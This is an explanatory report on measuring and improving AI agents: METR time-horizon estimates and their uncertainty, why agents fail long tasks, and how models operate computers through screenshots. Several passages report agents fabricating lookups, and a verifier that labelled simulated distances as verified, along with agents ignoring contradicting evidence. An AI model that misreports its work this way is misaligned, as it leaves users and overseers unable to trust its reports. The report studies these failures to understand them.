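METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its graph on 20 February 2026, with a first time-horizon estimate of about 14.5 hours and a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. Five days later, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the latest results had "turned the dial from feverish to panicked". The interval was more informative than the 14.5-hour figure, since its lower end was not far above the roughly five hours METR had reported for Claude Opus 4.5 and its upper end was more than two working weeks.

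On 3 March METR removed the mistaken penalty from its curve-fitting. The penalty had favoured flatter curves, which lengthen the 50% horizons of strong models and tend to shorten those of weak ones. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by about one-sixth, to 11 hours 59 minutes, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. This correction was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already published.

A few tasks can change a model's horizon more than the correction did. About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer could in theory train a model on it. When Barry left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Almost all of that drop came from removing the RE-Bench machine learning research problems. On four of these, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public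 tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry concluded that Opus 4.6 was probably just good at this type of problem.

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| First estimate, February 2026 | about 14 h 30 min |
| After the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
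| Public tasks left out | 7 h 11 min |
| Public tasks left out and adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Every figure in the table falls within the corrected interval, so METR's error bars were wide enough to cover them. Readers who quoted "12 hours" without the error bars left out that uncertainty. Most of the reanalyses lower the figure, so 12 hours looks more likely to be too high than too low.

Adding longer tasks is the obvious way to narrow these intervals. When METR did so in January 2026, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the upper limit for Opus 4.6, released a few weeks later, was 5.5 times its corrected estimate, so the newer model's interval was wide again. Running each model more often on the same tasks would help much less. If repeated runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs in METR's data would be all successes or all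 failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were, so another run on the same task usually repeats the earlier result.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the horizon estimates. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so an unusually easy task tends to raise all their estimates. Even so, Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. He said he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

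The uncertainty at the top of the scale also limits forecasts. Moss fitted four differently shaped trends to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and found that they fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR's case for an exponential rests partly on an earlier test, in which an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also sees no sign of the slowdown that an S-shaped trend would eventually bring. This evidence supports an exponential as a description of the six years to March 2025, but it doesn't distinguish a steady exponential from one that is gradually speeding up. Kwa notes that in the AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when AI will automate coding, the assumption about how much growth speeds up can move the date from 2028 to 2050.

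### What the horizon measures

Even a precise time horizon could mislead if the tasks measured the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is said to measure. For time horizons, Nguyen and Fithian break this into several questions. Do the tasks resemble the work people care about? Can one number for a model's ability and one for a task's difficulty account for the results? Does the time a task takes humans mean the same thing from task to task, and has METR measured it well? Does human time predict whether models succeed? Do equal increases in it mean the same thing everywhere on the scale? They analyse only the last two questions and assume favourable answers to the others. They find that human time predicts success well across METR's suite, except between 2 and 30 minutes. Because of that exception, equal increases in human time don't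 mean the same thing across the scale.

Nathan Witkin doesn't accept those assumptions. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, he objects that people share the graph as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, although it covers software tasks. Defenders of the graph often point out that time horizons in other fields show similar growth. Witkin replied in the comments on Transformer that those horizons have the same faults as METR's, because many rely on guessed human times and AI companies train their models heavily for the tests used to calculate them. If the measures do share these faults, their similar growth is weak support for any of them.

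Kwa concedes much of this. Companies can train a model on any task that a program can grade, so it is hard to build an automatically graded test that doesn't overstate how well models do real work. Test designers also tend to choose tasks that current models fail but that models might manage in a year or two, which could bias the trend. Kwa also can't explain a result from OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. The price of a job ought to reflect the hours it takes an engineer, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and whether models succeeded.

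A more basic problem is that it isn't clear what very long horizons would mean. Most months-long projects involve working with other people, but none of the tasks in METR's old suite does. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or with no feedback at all, and we can't tell from the old tasks. He still stands by the 2025 paper's long-run trend and its projection of a one-month horizon in about 2030, but a more accurate date wouldn't clarify what a one-month horizon means.

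### Units of capability

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises an objection that better data wouldn't remove. He argues that we can say AI is improving exponentially, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, only if we have a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement. AI capability has no such scale, unlike temperature, where going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise as going from 20°C to 30°C. A student who scores six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who scores four, but it doesn't follow that they are 50% better.

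Lewis argues that although time horizons are measured in real units, nobody has shown that capability is proportional to them. METR's corrected horizons are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, a gain of 426 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one step would be a larger advance than all earlier progress in AI, which had reached only 293 minutes. Lewis admits that this is an extreme case with wide error bars, and that on 80% horizons the step is only 40% as large as all earlier progress. But similar comparisons will keep appearing as long as horizons grow exponentially.

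Lewis also points out that horizons are almost a relabelling of raw scores. Each additional six percentage points on METR's tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so a fairly straight line of scores becomes an exponential curve of horizons. He thinks the exponential may arise because the time a person needs rises very steeply as tasks get harder for them. A person with rusty school maths might need weeks of study to answer a question that a doctoral student can answer in an hour, yet few people would call the student hundreds of times better at maths. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, steady progress in AI will look exponential when measured in human time.

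This undermines statements about how much more capable one model is than another, and it means that whether "AI capability is growing exponentially" is true depends on the scale one picks. It does not change how the models rank, since a model that does better on a good test is probably more capable. It also hardly affects the horizon as METR defines it. Whether models will soon succeed half the time at tasks that take METR's testers 167 hours is a factual question that can be answered without a unit of capability. The horizon is still a natural measure for someone who wants to know when AI could take over work of a certain length, provided that the tasks resemble the work.

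Lewis is more speculative about the acceleration in 2024. Models' scores on METR's suite began to rise faster at around 25%, roughly where the very short tasks end and the longer HCAST tasks begin. He suggests that the longer tasks separate good models from slightly better ones more sharply, because small differences in reliability add up over many steps. Steady improvement would then appear to speed up where the longer tasks begin. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows a similar acceleration at about the same time, but Lewis thinks it may be distorted in the same way. He estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and they lean towards the mathematics, coding and reasoning that newer models are good at.

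He calls this evidence far from conclusive, and the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is an obvious rival explanation. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis can't distinguish between the two explanations, because it assumes that every task separates models equally sharply. If Lewis is right, the recent doubling times would still describe the recent models, nearly all of which are well past the join. But it would be a mistake to compare those doubling times with the slower ones from before 2024 and conclude that AI research itself had sped up.

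## Why do models fail long tasks when they can do each step?

Every step in a long task is another chance to go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and can't repair mistakes. Its chance of getting *n* steps right is then *p*^*n*. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 90% chance of finishing ten steps, a 37% chance of finishing a hundred, and almost no chance of finishing a thousand.

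Setting *p*^*n* equal to a success rate *s* and solving for *n* gives the length of task that the agent completes at that rate:

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

| Success on each step | Steps at which overall success falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to explain how progress can seem to slow on short tests while the tasks that models complete keep getting longer. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% adds half a percentage point but doubles the length of task a model can complete. The next doubling takes a quarter of a point, and the one after that an eighth. A benchmark of single steps would show scores levelling off just below 100%.

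### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, using minutes of human time in place of steps. In his model, an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute that the task would take a person. Success then declines the way a radioactive material decays, and the agent's 50% time horizon *T* is its half-life:

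chance of success on a task of length *t* = (1/2)^(*t*/*T*)

This would explain why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a 16-hour one simply by working through it in two halves. If it has a 50% chance of completing each half, it has a 25% chance of completing both.

The model uses one number per agent instead of the two in METR's logistic curve. Ord thought the model fitted the 2025 results about as well, though he hadn't formally compared the two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which an agent must get right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

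The model is also easy to test because it has only one parameter. If the model is right, the 80% horizon must be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 (about 0.32) times the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon, minutes | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon from METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 19 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 44 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 93 | 27 |

Ord considered the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough, given the noise in the data. GPT-5's shortfall is larger but not decisive. The LessWrong thread *tdko's shortform* gives METR's 95% interval for its 80% horizon as 8 to 65 minutes, which includes 44. The biggest miss is for Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

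All three predictions miss in the same direction, which is evidence against a single half-life. But the 80% horizons are a weak test and don't rule it out. METR doesn't measure them separately, and the largest increase among Barry's alternative curves would raise GPT-5's 80% horizon above the predicted 44 minutes.

### Mixing easy and hard tasks

GPT-5's results on individual tasks suggest why its 80% horizon is so short. Of the METR tasks near its 50% horizon, it always solved about a third and never solved another third. If all tasks carried the same risk of failure per minute, GPT-5 would pass some runs and fail others on nearly all of these tasks.

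A mixture of easy and hard tasks shortens the 80% horizon relative to the 50% horizon, even if the risk of failure is constant throughout each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 24 hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the rest. On two-hour tasks, it succeeds 94% of the time on the easy ones and 6% of the time on the hard ones, so its 50% horizon is about two hours. To succeed 80% of the time overall, it must also pass more than half of the hard tasks, which it can do only if they take about 21 minutes or less. The ratio of the two horizons is 0.17, close to GPT-5's 0.18.

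Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote. In February 2026 he went further in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, saying that his constant rate was probably wrong. A reanalysis of METR's data had added a second number, *k*, that lets the risk of failure change during a task. The risk is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for people. A *k* of 0.6 predicts an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for GPT-5, which is much closer to METR's 25 minutes than the constant-rate prediction. Because *k* was clearly below 1 for every model, Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

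The better fit doesn't establish that the risk of failure falls as a model works through a task. In a marathon where half the runners are untrained, the dropout rate falls after the first hour because the untrained runners have already quit, even though nobody is getting less tired. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the same effect could explain METR's curves. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, a mixture of tasks with constant risks could produce exactly the same curve, and so could a mixture of tasks with rising risks.

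Repeated runs can help tell these explanations apart. If the risk within each task is constant, the chance that two runs both succeed should equal the chance that a single run succeeds on tasks twice as long. Zhao found that for METR's strongest models, two runs both succeeded more often than this, which suggests that risk rises as a task goes on. The result held for the five strongest models in METR's original data and for nine of the ten strongest on the enlarged suite. It held for none of those ten when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing.

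Even the stronger version of this result depends on the assumption that the first half-hour of a long task is no harder than a half-hour task. METR's data record only whether an agent completed the whole task, so they can rarely show whether the assumption is false. Researchers can test it with artificial tasks where they can check every step.

### Failing with the plan in hand

Sinha and colleagues designed such a task to separate carrying out a plan from making one. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in it. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. If "apple" is worth 40 and "chair" is worth −15, the correct replies are 40 and then 25. The prompt contains the dictionary and each word determines the next step, so the model doesn't need outside knowledge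 or a plan of its own.

Almost every model got the first turn right. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. For a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not fall below 50% until turn 69. Larger models went much longer without an error than smaller ones, even when both were near-perfect on the first turn, so their advantage didn't come from knowing how to do a step.

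The models also became less accurate as they went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early mistake didn't make every later turn count as wrong. They suspected that the decline came from either the growing length of the conversation or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, they replaced the model's past replies with invented ones, chose what share of these would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

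Smaller models lost accuracy as the task got longer, and the loss was visible by turn 100 even when every earlier reply was correct. The largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were still nearly perfect at that point. When the researchers added errors to the history, accuracy fell further, including in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

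The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models used thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. At turn 100, they were about as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. The researchers suggest that training with rewards may push models toward the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Dropping the reasoning from earlier turns may also help, because the model then works on each turn afresh. Prompting ordinary models to check their answers didn't completely solve the problem.

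Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add up the numbers for more than six words at once. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176, each with at least 80% accuracy. All of these are 2025 models, and adding numbers is far simpler than most work. Still, the researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including one on online shopping.

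### The same steps in a longer task

Task length can still hurt a model's performance when it uses reasoning. Zhao tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, with reasoning switched on. The model was given a starting number and two lists. At each step, it had to multiply its current number by the next entry in one list and add the next entry from the other. For example, starting from 3, with entries of 2 and 1, one step gives 7. Some tasks had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more.

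In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Three further experiments gave the same result, including one with a different model, gpt-oss-20b, whose success on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48. The early steps of a long task can therefore be harder than the same steps in a short one, contrary to the assumption behind the calculation from METR's repeated runs.

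Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens, which is very little for a current model. The experiment can't show whether the model had trouble finding its place in a longer list or lost track during the longer reasoning that came with it. When Zhao gave the model the correct value after step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to roughly that of a short task. Splitting up a long job can therefore help a lot, as long as somebody can check the result of one part before the next begins.

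Real agents often have to split their work without that verification, when the scaffold drops or summarises earlier parts of a long run. Dropping them can reduce self-conditioning, as Sinha and colleagues found when they removed earlier turns from the history of models that didn't reason first. But in their task, the model needs only the latest total from those earlier turns. In the invoice errand from the start of this report, a summary that kept the amount but not that it came from an unrevised invoice would make the mistake very hard to notice later.

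Wang, Wen and colleagues found that agents kept and reused false information in 74 of 95 failures. It was often in the plan or in a sheet of facts the agents had written for themselves. In such cases the agent's memory works as intended, so a larger one would still preserve the mistake. Agents also lose true information, as when models running a simulated vending business forgot orders they had placed.

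### Errors that nobody repairs

The compounding formula assumes that an agent never repairs a mistake. Suppose it gets 1% of steps wrong but catches and fully fixes nine out of ten of those errors. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an error behind, so the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, the same as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that agents make no more mistakes on long tasks than on short ones, and that they fail almost entirely because they rarely catch or reverse an early mistake. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Sinha and colleagues and of Zhao, who measured error rates that rose with task length. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the tasks. A model adding up numbers gets no sign that its total is wrong, but an agent working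 in a real program often does get signs of its mistakes, so failing to notice them explains more of its failures.

Records of agents' runs support the idea that fatal mistakes come early. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) hand-annotated 1,794 runs of command-line coding agents, covering seven models and three scaffolds. Most failures started with a mistaken belief. They typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover.

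In November 2026, Wang, Wen and colleagues studied what happened between the mistake and the failure in 95 failed runs. The runs came from six multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task, and most of the tasks involved researching and answering a question. For each run, a separate instance of Claude read the full trajectory and filled in a 38-field form, recording the earliest error that contributed to the final failure, any evidence against that error, and the agents' response.

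Of the failures, 42% began with a wrong decision made despite adequate information, and 26% began with a fabrication, such as a claim to have looked something up when no agent had. In the collection that supplied 88 of the runs, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through and typically took 67% of the run's length to show in the outcome.

The agents usually had enough information to notice the error. In 68 of the 95 runs, the trajectory contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

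An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the agents repeated the same loop in a slightly different form.

The study's design nearly guarantees that last result. The researchers looked only at failed runs and picked out an error that had survived to the end. This excluded runs in which an agent caught an early mistake and went on to succeed, so the study can't show how often agents recover. The unused evidence is more informative because the design didn't require it to be there.

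The sample is also limited because 59 of the 95 runs came from a system whose typical run lasted only nine steps, and both collections date from 2025, before the current models. The researchers report no systematic human check of Claude's annotations, but they compared them with existing human labels for the decisive mistake in 88 runs. Claude's choice was within one step of the human label in 59% of these. Claude more often chose an earlier step than a later one, usually because the wrong assumption behind a later action was already in a plan. The researchers manually checked the 11 runs in which it chose a later step.

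### Stopping too early

An agent also has to judge when it has finished. Wang, Wen and colleagues classed 22 of the 95 runs as ending prematurely. They traced eight of these to a wrong decision, four to a fault in a tool or its connection, and three to a fabrication. An agent that wrongly believes it has checked something has no reason to keep working, so it stops before it can find evidence to the contrary. Kwa and colleagues also found premature stopping among the failed runs they read from OpenAI's o1.

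In the multi-agent runs, agents more often made the opposite mistake, repeating steps they had already taken in 33 runs. A simple limit on repetition would stop some of these loops, but it could also end a run in which the agent needs several attempts.

Sometimes the software around the model causes the early stop. In Magentic-One, one agent, the orchestrator, directs several others. In 26 of 58 failed Magentic-One runs, the orchestrator crashed because the model provider's content filter rejected one of its requests. In 25 of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of those 25 failures, usually the one that browsed the web. Anyone using these labels to study why agents fail would blame models for a fault in the software around them.

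### Which remedies reach the error

For each failure, Wang, Wen and colleagues also had Claude list the controls that could have observed the error and acted on it.

| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| A written agreement on the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the actual files, pages or programs before acting | 43% |
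| Rules for ending stalled or repetitive runs | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |

These are judgments from reading the trajectories. The researchers didn't rerun the agents with the controls in place, so the percentages don't measure how many failures each control would prevent.

Computer systems often save their state regularly so that they can return to the last good copy when something breaks. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule for stopping, so the restored agents would have made the same mistake again.

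Adding a judge isn't enough if it has only the information the agents had and repeats the same checks. In 44 of the failed runs, the system had already checked the work and wrongly approved it. Sixteen of these failures began with a fabrication, which a judge could have caught by requiring a source. In six others, agents had passed on a garbled or incorrect version of the task, so a judge would have needed to check the user's original request.

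## How does a model operate a computer?

Besides the usual difficulties of long tasks, an agent that works through the screen has to turn an intention, such as opening a menu, into a position on a screenshot.

### One step on the screen

In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, a user asks the model to make sure a web page's filter panel is open and then type "penguin" in the search box. The model may begin by requesting only a screenshot. If it shows the panel is already open, the model asks for a left click 405 pixels from the left edge and 157 from the top, and then for "penguin" to be typed. The scaffold performs both actions in order and returns a new screenshot. If the word is in the box, the model answers in ordinary text, and the loop ends. Each request has the status "completed" once the model has finished writing it, even though the scaffold has yet to act on it.

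The model can also work from an accessibility tree, a text description of the interface used by screen-reading software for blind people. It lists buttons, menus and text fields with their labels. OpenAI describes a similar set-up for web pages, in which the model receives the text of a visitor-badge form, a text box labelled "Name" and a button labelled "Create badge". The model can refer to these controls directly, so it doesn't need their coordinates.

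Text descriptions can be very long and may leave out things that appear only as pictures, such as shapes in a drawing program. Xie, Zhang and colleagues, in *OSWORLD* (2024), gave models screenshots, accessibility trees or both. The extra information helped some models and misled others.

Besides clicking and pressing keys, agents in OSWORLD could wait, declare the task finished or declare it impossible. Waiting matters because a screenshot taken too soon may show a window that hasn't finished loading.

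### The skills involved

Suppose an agent has to remove a duplicate row from a spreadsheet. It reads a screenshot to find the duplicate. It also has to know how the program works, since pressing Delete usually empties the cells but leaves the row in place. To select the row, it has to click on the right row number. Finding the exact place on the screen for an intended action is called grounding. Finally, the agent has to check the next screenshot to see whether the row is gone.

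The models that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024 misjudged coordinates, knew little about particular programs, repeated actions and couldn't cope with unexpected windows. Checking the result of an action is still a weakness. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without looking, and advises developers to tell it to inspect a screenshot after every step.

A model can be better at one of these skills than at another. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) reports that in internal tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked more precisely than Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus was the stronger reasoner. Anthropic suggests developers can have one model plan and another click. The later Opus 4.7 clicked about as precisely as Sonnet 4.6.

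More reasoning helps a model plan and recover from surprises, but it helps less with pointing. For the Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic found that the maximum reasoning setting used more tokens than the high setting without improving accuracy.

### Why small targets are hard

If the scaffold reduces a screenshot from 1920 to 1280 pixels wide, a toolbar icon 20 pixels wide shrinks to about 13 pixels. A click aimed at the icon's centre can then be off by less than 7 pixels to either side. A horizontal error of 10 pixels in the reduced screenshot becomes 15 pixels on the real screen, where the icon's edge is only 10 pixels from its centre, so the click misses the icon and may hit its neighbour.

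Higher-resolution screens make the problem worse. In Anthropic's example, a 16-pixel checkbox on a screen 3840 pixels wide shrinks to about 5 pixels when the screenshot is scaled down to 1280 pixels wide. Scaffolds shrink screenshots because models only accept images up to a certain size. The Claude 4.6 models accept up to 1.15 million pixels, fewer than the 2.07 million on a 1920-by-1080 screen. Opus 4.7 accepts up to 3.75 million, so screenshots of that screen don't need to be shrunk.

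The scaffold must also convert the model's coordinates back to the size of the real screen. Suppose the model picks a button in the middle of a 1280-pixel-wide screenshot, 640 pixels from the left edge. If the scaffold sends 640 to a 1920-pixel-wide screen without converting it, the click lands only a third of the way across. The run then looks like a grounding failure, although the model pointed to the right place.

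A scaffold can help by letting the model zoom in on part of the screen before it clicks. The model can also use keyboard shortcuts instead of clicking small targets.

### Testing grounding alone

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests grounding separately from the rest of computer use. It has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications and three operating systems. People with at least five years' experience with the software captured the screens and marked the targets. For each instruction, the model picks a point on the screenshot, and its answer is correct if that point falls inside the target's box.

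The targets cover 0.07% of the screen on average. On a 1920-by-1080 screen, that is the area of a square about 38 pixels wide. The average in the earlier ScreenSpot test was 2.01%, or a square about 204 pixels wide. The best model that Li and colleagues tested, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9%. Its score rose to 48.1% when GPT-4o suggested which parts of the screen to search.

*GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a model choose which parts of the screen to enlarge. Other software first lists the text and controls on the screen with their positions. The model picks a region, sees it enlarged, and then either picks a smaller region or clicks. It also checks each choice against the instruction and returns to the full screen if it rejects the choice.

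| System | ScreenSpot-Pro score |
|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% |
| OS-Atlas-7B with GPT-4o guiding the search | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with GUI-Lens | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.5 with GUI-Lens | 87.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% |

The gain for Opus 4.7 suggests that it often recognised the target but couldn't locate it precisely in the full screenshot. The choice of which region to enlarge also seems to matter. Fu and colleagues got better results when the model picked the region than when the software zoomed in around the model's first guess, because a bad first guess could leave the target out of view. Anthropic found that cutting screenshots into fixed tiles didn't help.

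Icons are harder to find than text. Without close-ups, Opus 4.7 found 68.8% of the text targets but only 38.9% of the icons. A model can read the label on an "Export" button, but it has to know what an unlabelled icon means and distinguish it from the icons around it.

Good grounding doesn't require a very large model. *MHVF* (2026) lists a published score of 80.1% with zooming for GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small model specialised for interfaces. GPT-5.5 scored lower without close-ups. But the best general model has since overtaken such specialists. *GroundAnything* (2026) reports 93.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.0% for its own specialised model.

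Astra missed about 108 of the 1,581 targets, so the test has little room left to distinguish better models. The test also covers only part of what an agent does, because the instruction tells the model what to find and the picture doesn't change. A model could score 100% and still choose the wrong menu in a real task, or fail to notice that a menu didn't open.

### Clicking, programming interfaces and scripts

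Suppose an agent has to add up every unpaid invoice in an accounting program. It can read the amounts off the screen. If the program has a programming interface (a set of operations that other software can call), the agent can request all the unpaid invoices at once. It can also write a script that adds up the amounts in an exported file.

| Route | Speed | Typical problem | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
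| Clicking | Slow, with repeated screenshots | Missed targets and long chains of actions | Almost any program with a display |
| Programming interface | Fast, since one request can replace many clicks | The necessary operation is missing | Programs that provide one |
| Script | Fast, especially for repetitive work | One mistake can affect every item | Files and programs that code can reach |

In *OpenComputer*'s tests, commands and scripts were much faster than clicking, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed fewer tasks with them than through the screen, where it completed 73.0%.

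Reliability can be compared fairly only if both routes offer the same operations. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* makes such a comparison in four competitions, using the same model and task inputs for both routes. The scores were within four points of each other, and the screen scored higher in two of the competitions. Using the screen therefore made little difference to accuracy for the Gemini Flash models in these tests.

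*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* reports a much bigger advantage for commands on phones. Every command-line agent beat every screen agent, and the gaps were largest on tasks that involved ranking, totalling or filtering many records. This makes sense, since a command can process a whole list while a screen agent has to scroll through it. But the researchers chose tasks that suit commands, and the command-line agents used models such as Claude Opus 4.7 while the screen agents used much smaller ones. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap came from the interface.

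Zhou and colleagues found that screen agents did best when the program's own menus and forms laid out the procedure. Spelling out the procedure mostly reduced wasted exploration, and some failures remained. The command-line agents' results varied more and tracked the quality of their commands.

Agents still need the screen for work that has no public programming interface. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) gives the examples of administration panels, other companies' dashboards and processes with many forms. For this reason, the agent in *ClawGUI* (2026) uses the screen only when it can't use commands.

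A model can also operate the screen by writing code that moves the mouse and presses keys. OpenAI recommends this for GPT-6 Astra instead of having the model request each action separately. The code can repeat an action or make it depend on a condition. If the code clicks by position, the model still has to find the right coordinates.

### Several actions in one call

A model can output commands for several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot. This saves time because the scaffold doesn't have to wait for the model between actions.

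Taking several actions per call can also save a lot of money. Anthropic estimates that each screenshot uses about 1,000–1,800 tokens, and a simple scaffold resends the whole history with every call. If an agent takes 20 actions one at a time, with a screenshot before each, the model processes one screenshot on the first call, two on the second, and so on up to 20, for a total of 210. With five actions per call, it makes four calls and processes only 10 screenshots. In practice the saving is smaller, because scaffolds can drop old screenshots and providers can charge a tenth of the usual price for repeated input.

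Requesting several actions at once is risky because the model plans later actions without seeing the results of earlier ones. For example, it might ask to click a search box, type a customer's name and press Enter. If a chat window has just opened over the search box, the agent sends the name to whoever is in the chat.

When a model's reply contains several actions, Anthropic tells developers to run them in order and stop at the first failure. But the scaffold can't stop at a failure it doesn't detect, and clicking the wrong button doesn't normally produce an error, because the click itself succeeded. Anthropic recommends grouping actions that don't depend on each other's results, such as filling in several fields of a form, and not grouping actions when the agent is exploring or recovering from a mistake. Where a person has to approve important actions, the scaffold should ask before each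 one, since a single reply could both fill in a form and submit it.

### How models learn to do this

Developers usually start with a general model that can already read images and reason. One way to teach it to use a computer is to record people at work and train the model to predict their next action from the screen and the instruction. This teaches it common procedures, but each recording shows only one way to do a task. If the people rarely make mistakes, the recordings also contain few examples of how to recover from them.

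Another way is to let agents attempt tasks and learn from the results. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), by the Venus Team at the Chinese company Ant Group, describes this process. The team started with two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B, and collected practice tasks from more than 170 phone apps as well as websites and desktop programs. Software used help pages and user discussions to list what each program could do, then generated tasks with a stated starting point and expected result. The agents' successes and failures on these tasks helped determine which ones they attempted next.

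The training had three stages. The models first learned from a large collection of trajectories, after people and automated checks had removed the bad ones. The team then trained separate versions for grounding, phones, websites, desktops and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to block bots). This second stage used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good actions. It was offline, so the models learned from stored steps instead of operating live software.

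Finally, the team combined these specialists into one model. The combined model proposed an action, and the relevant specialist scored it. If the model was right to click but picked the wrong place, training focused on the action, including its position. If it chose to scroll when it should have clicked, training corrected the type of action and ignored the scrolling distance, which no longer mattered.

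Rewarding the right behaviour is harder for whole tasks than for single clicks. A program can check whether a click falls inside a box, but it may wrongly mark a half-finished booking as complete. Reinforcement learning would then reward the agent for stopping early. The Venus Team looked for specific visual evidence that a task was complete and had several different models vote on whether it was.

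Grounding can have its own training stages. *GroundGUI* (2026) first trained a model on examples of correct answers, then used reinforcement learning and a stronger model's guidance on 12,000 more samples. It left out screenshots identical to those in one of its tests so that the model couldn't rely on remembered answers.

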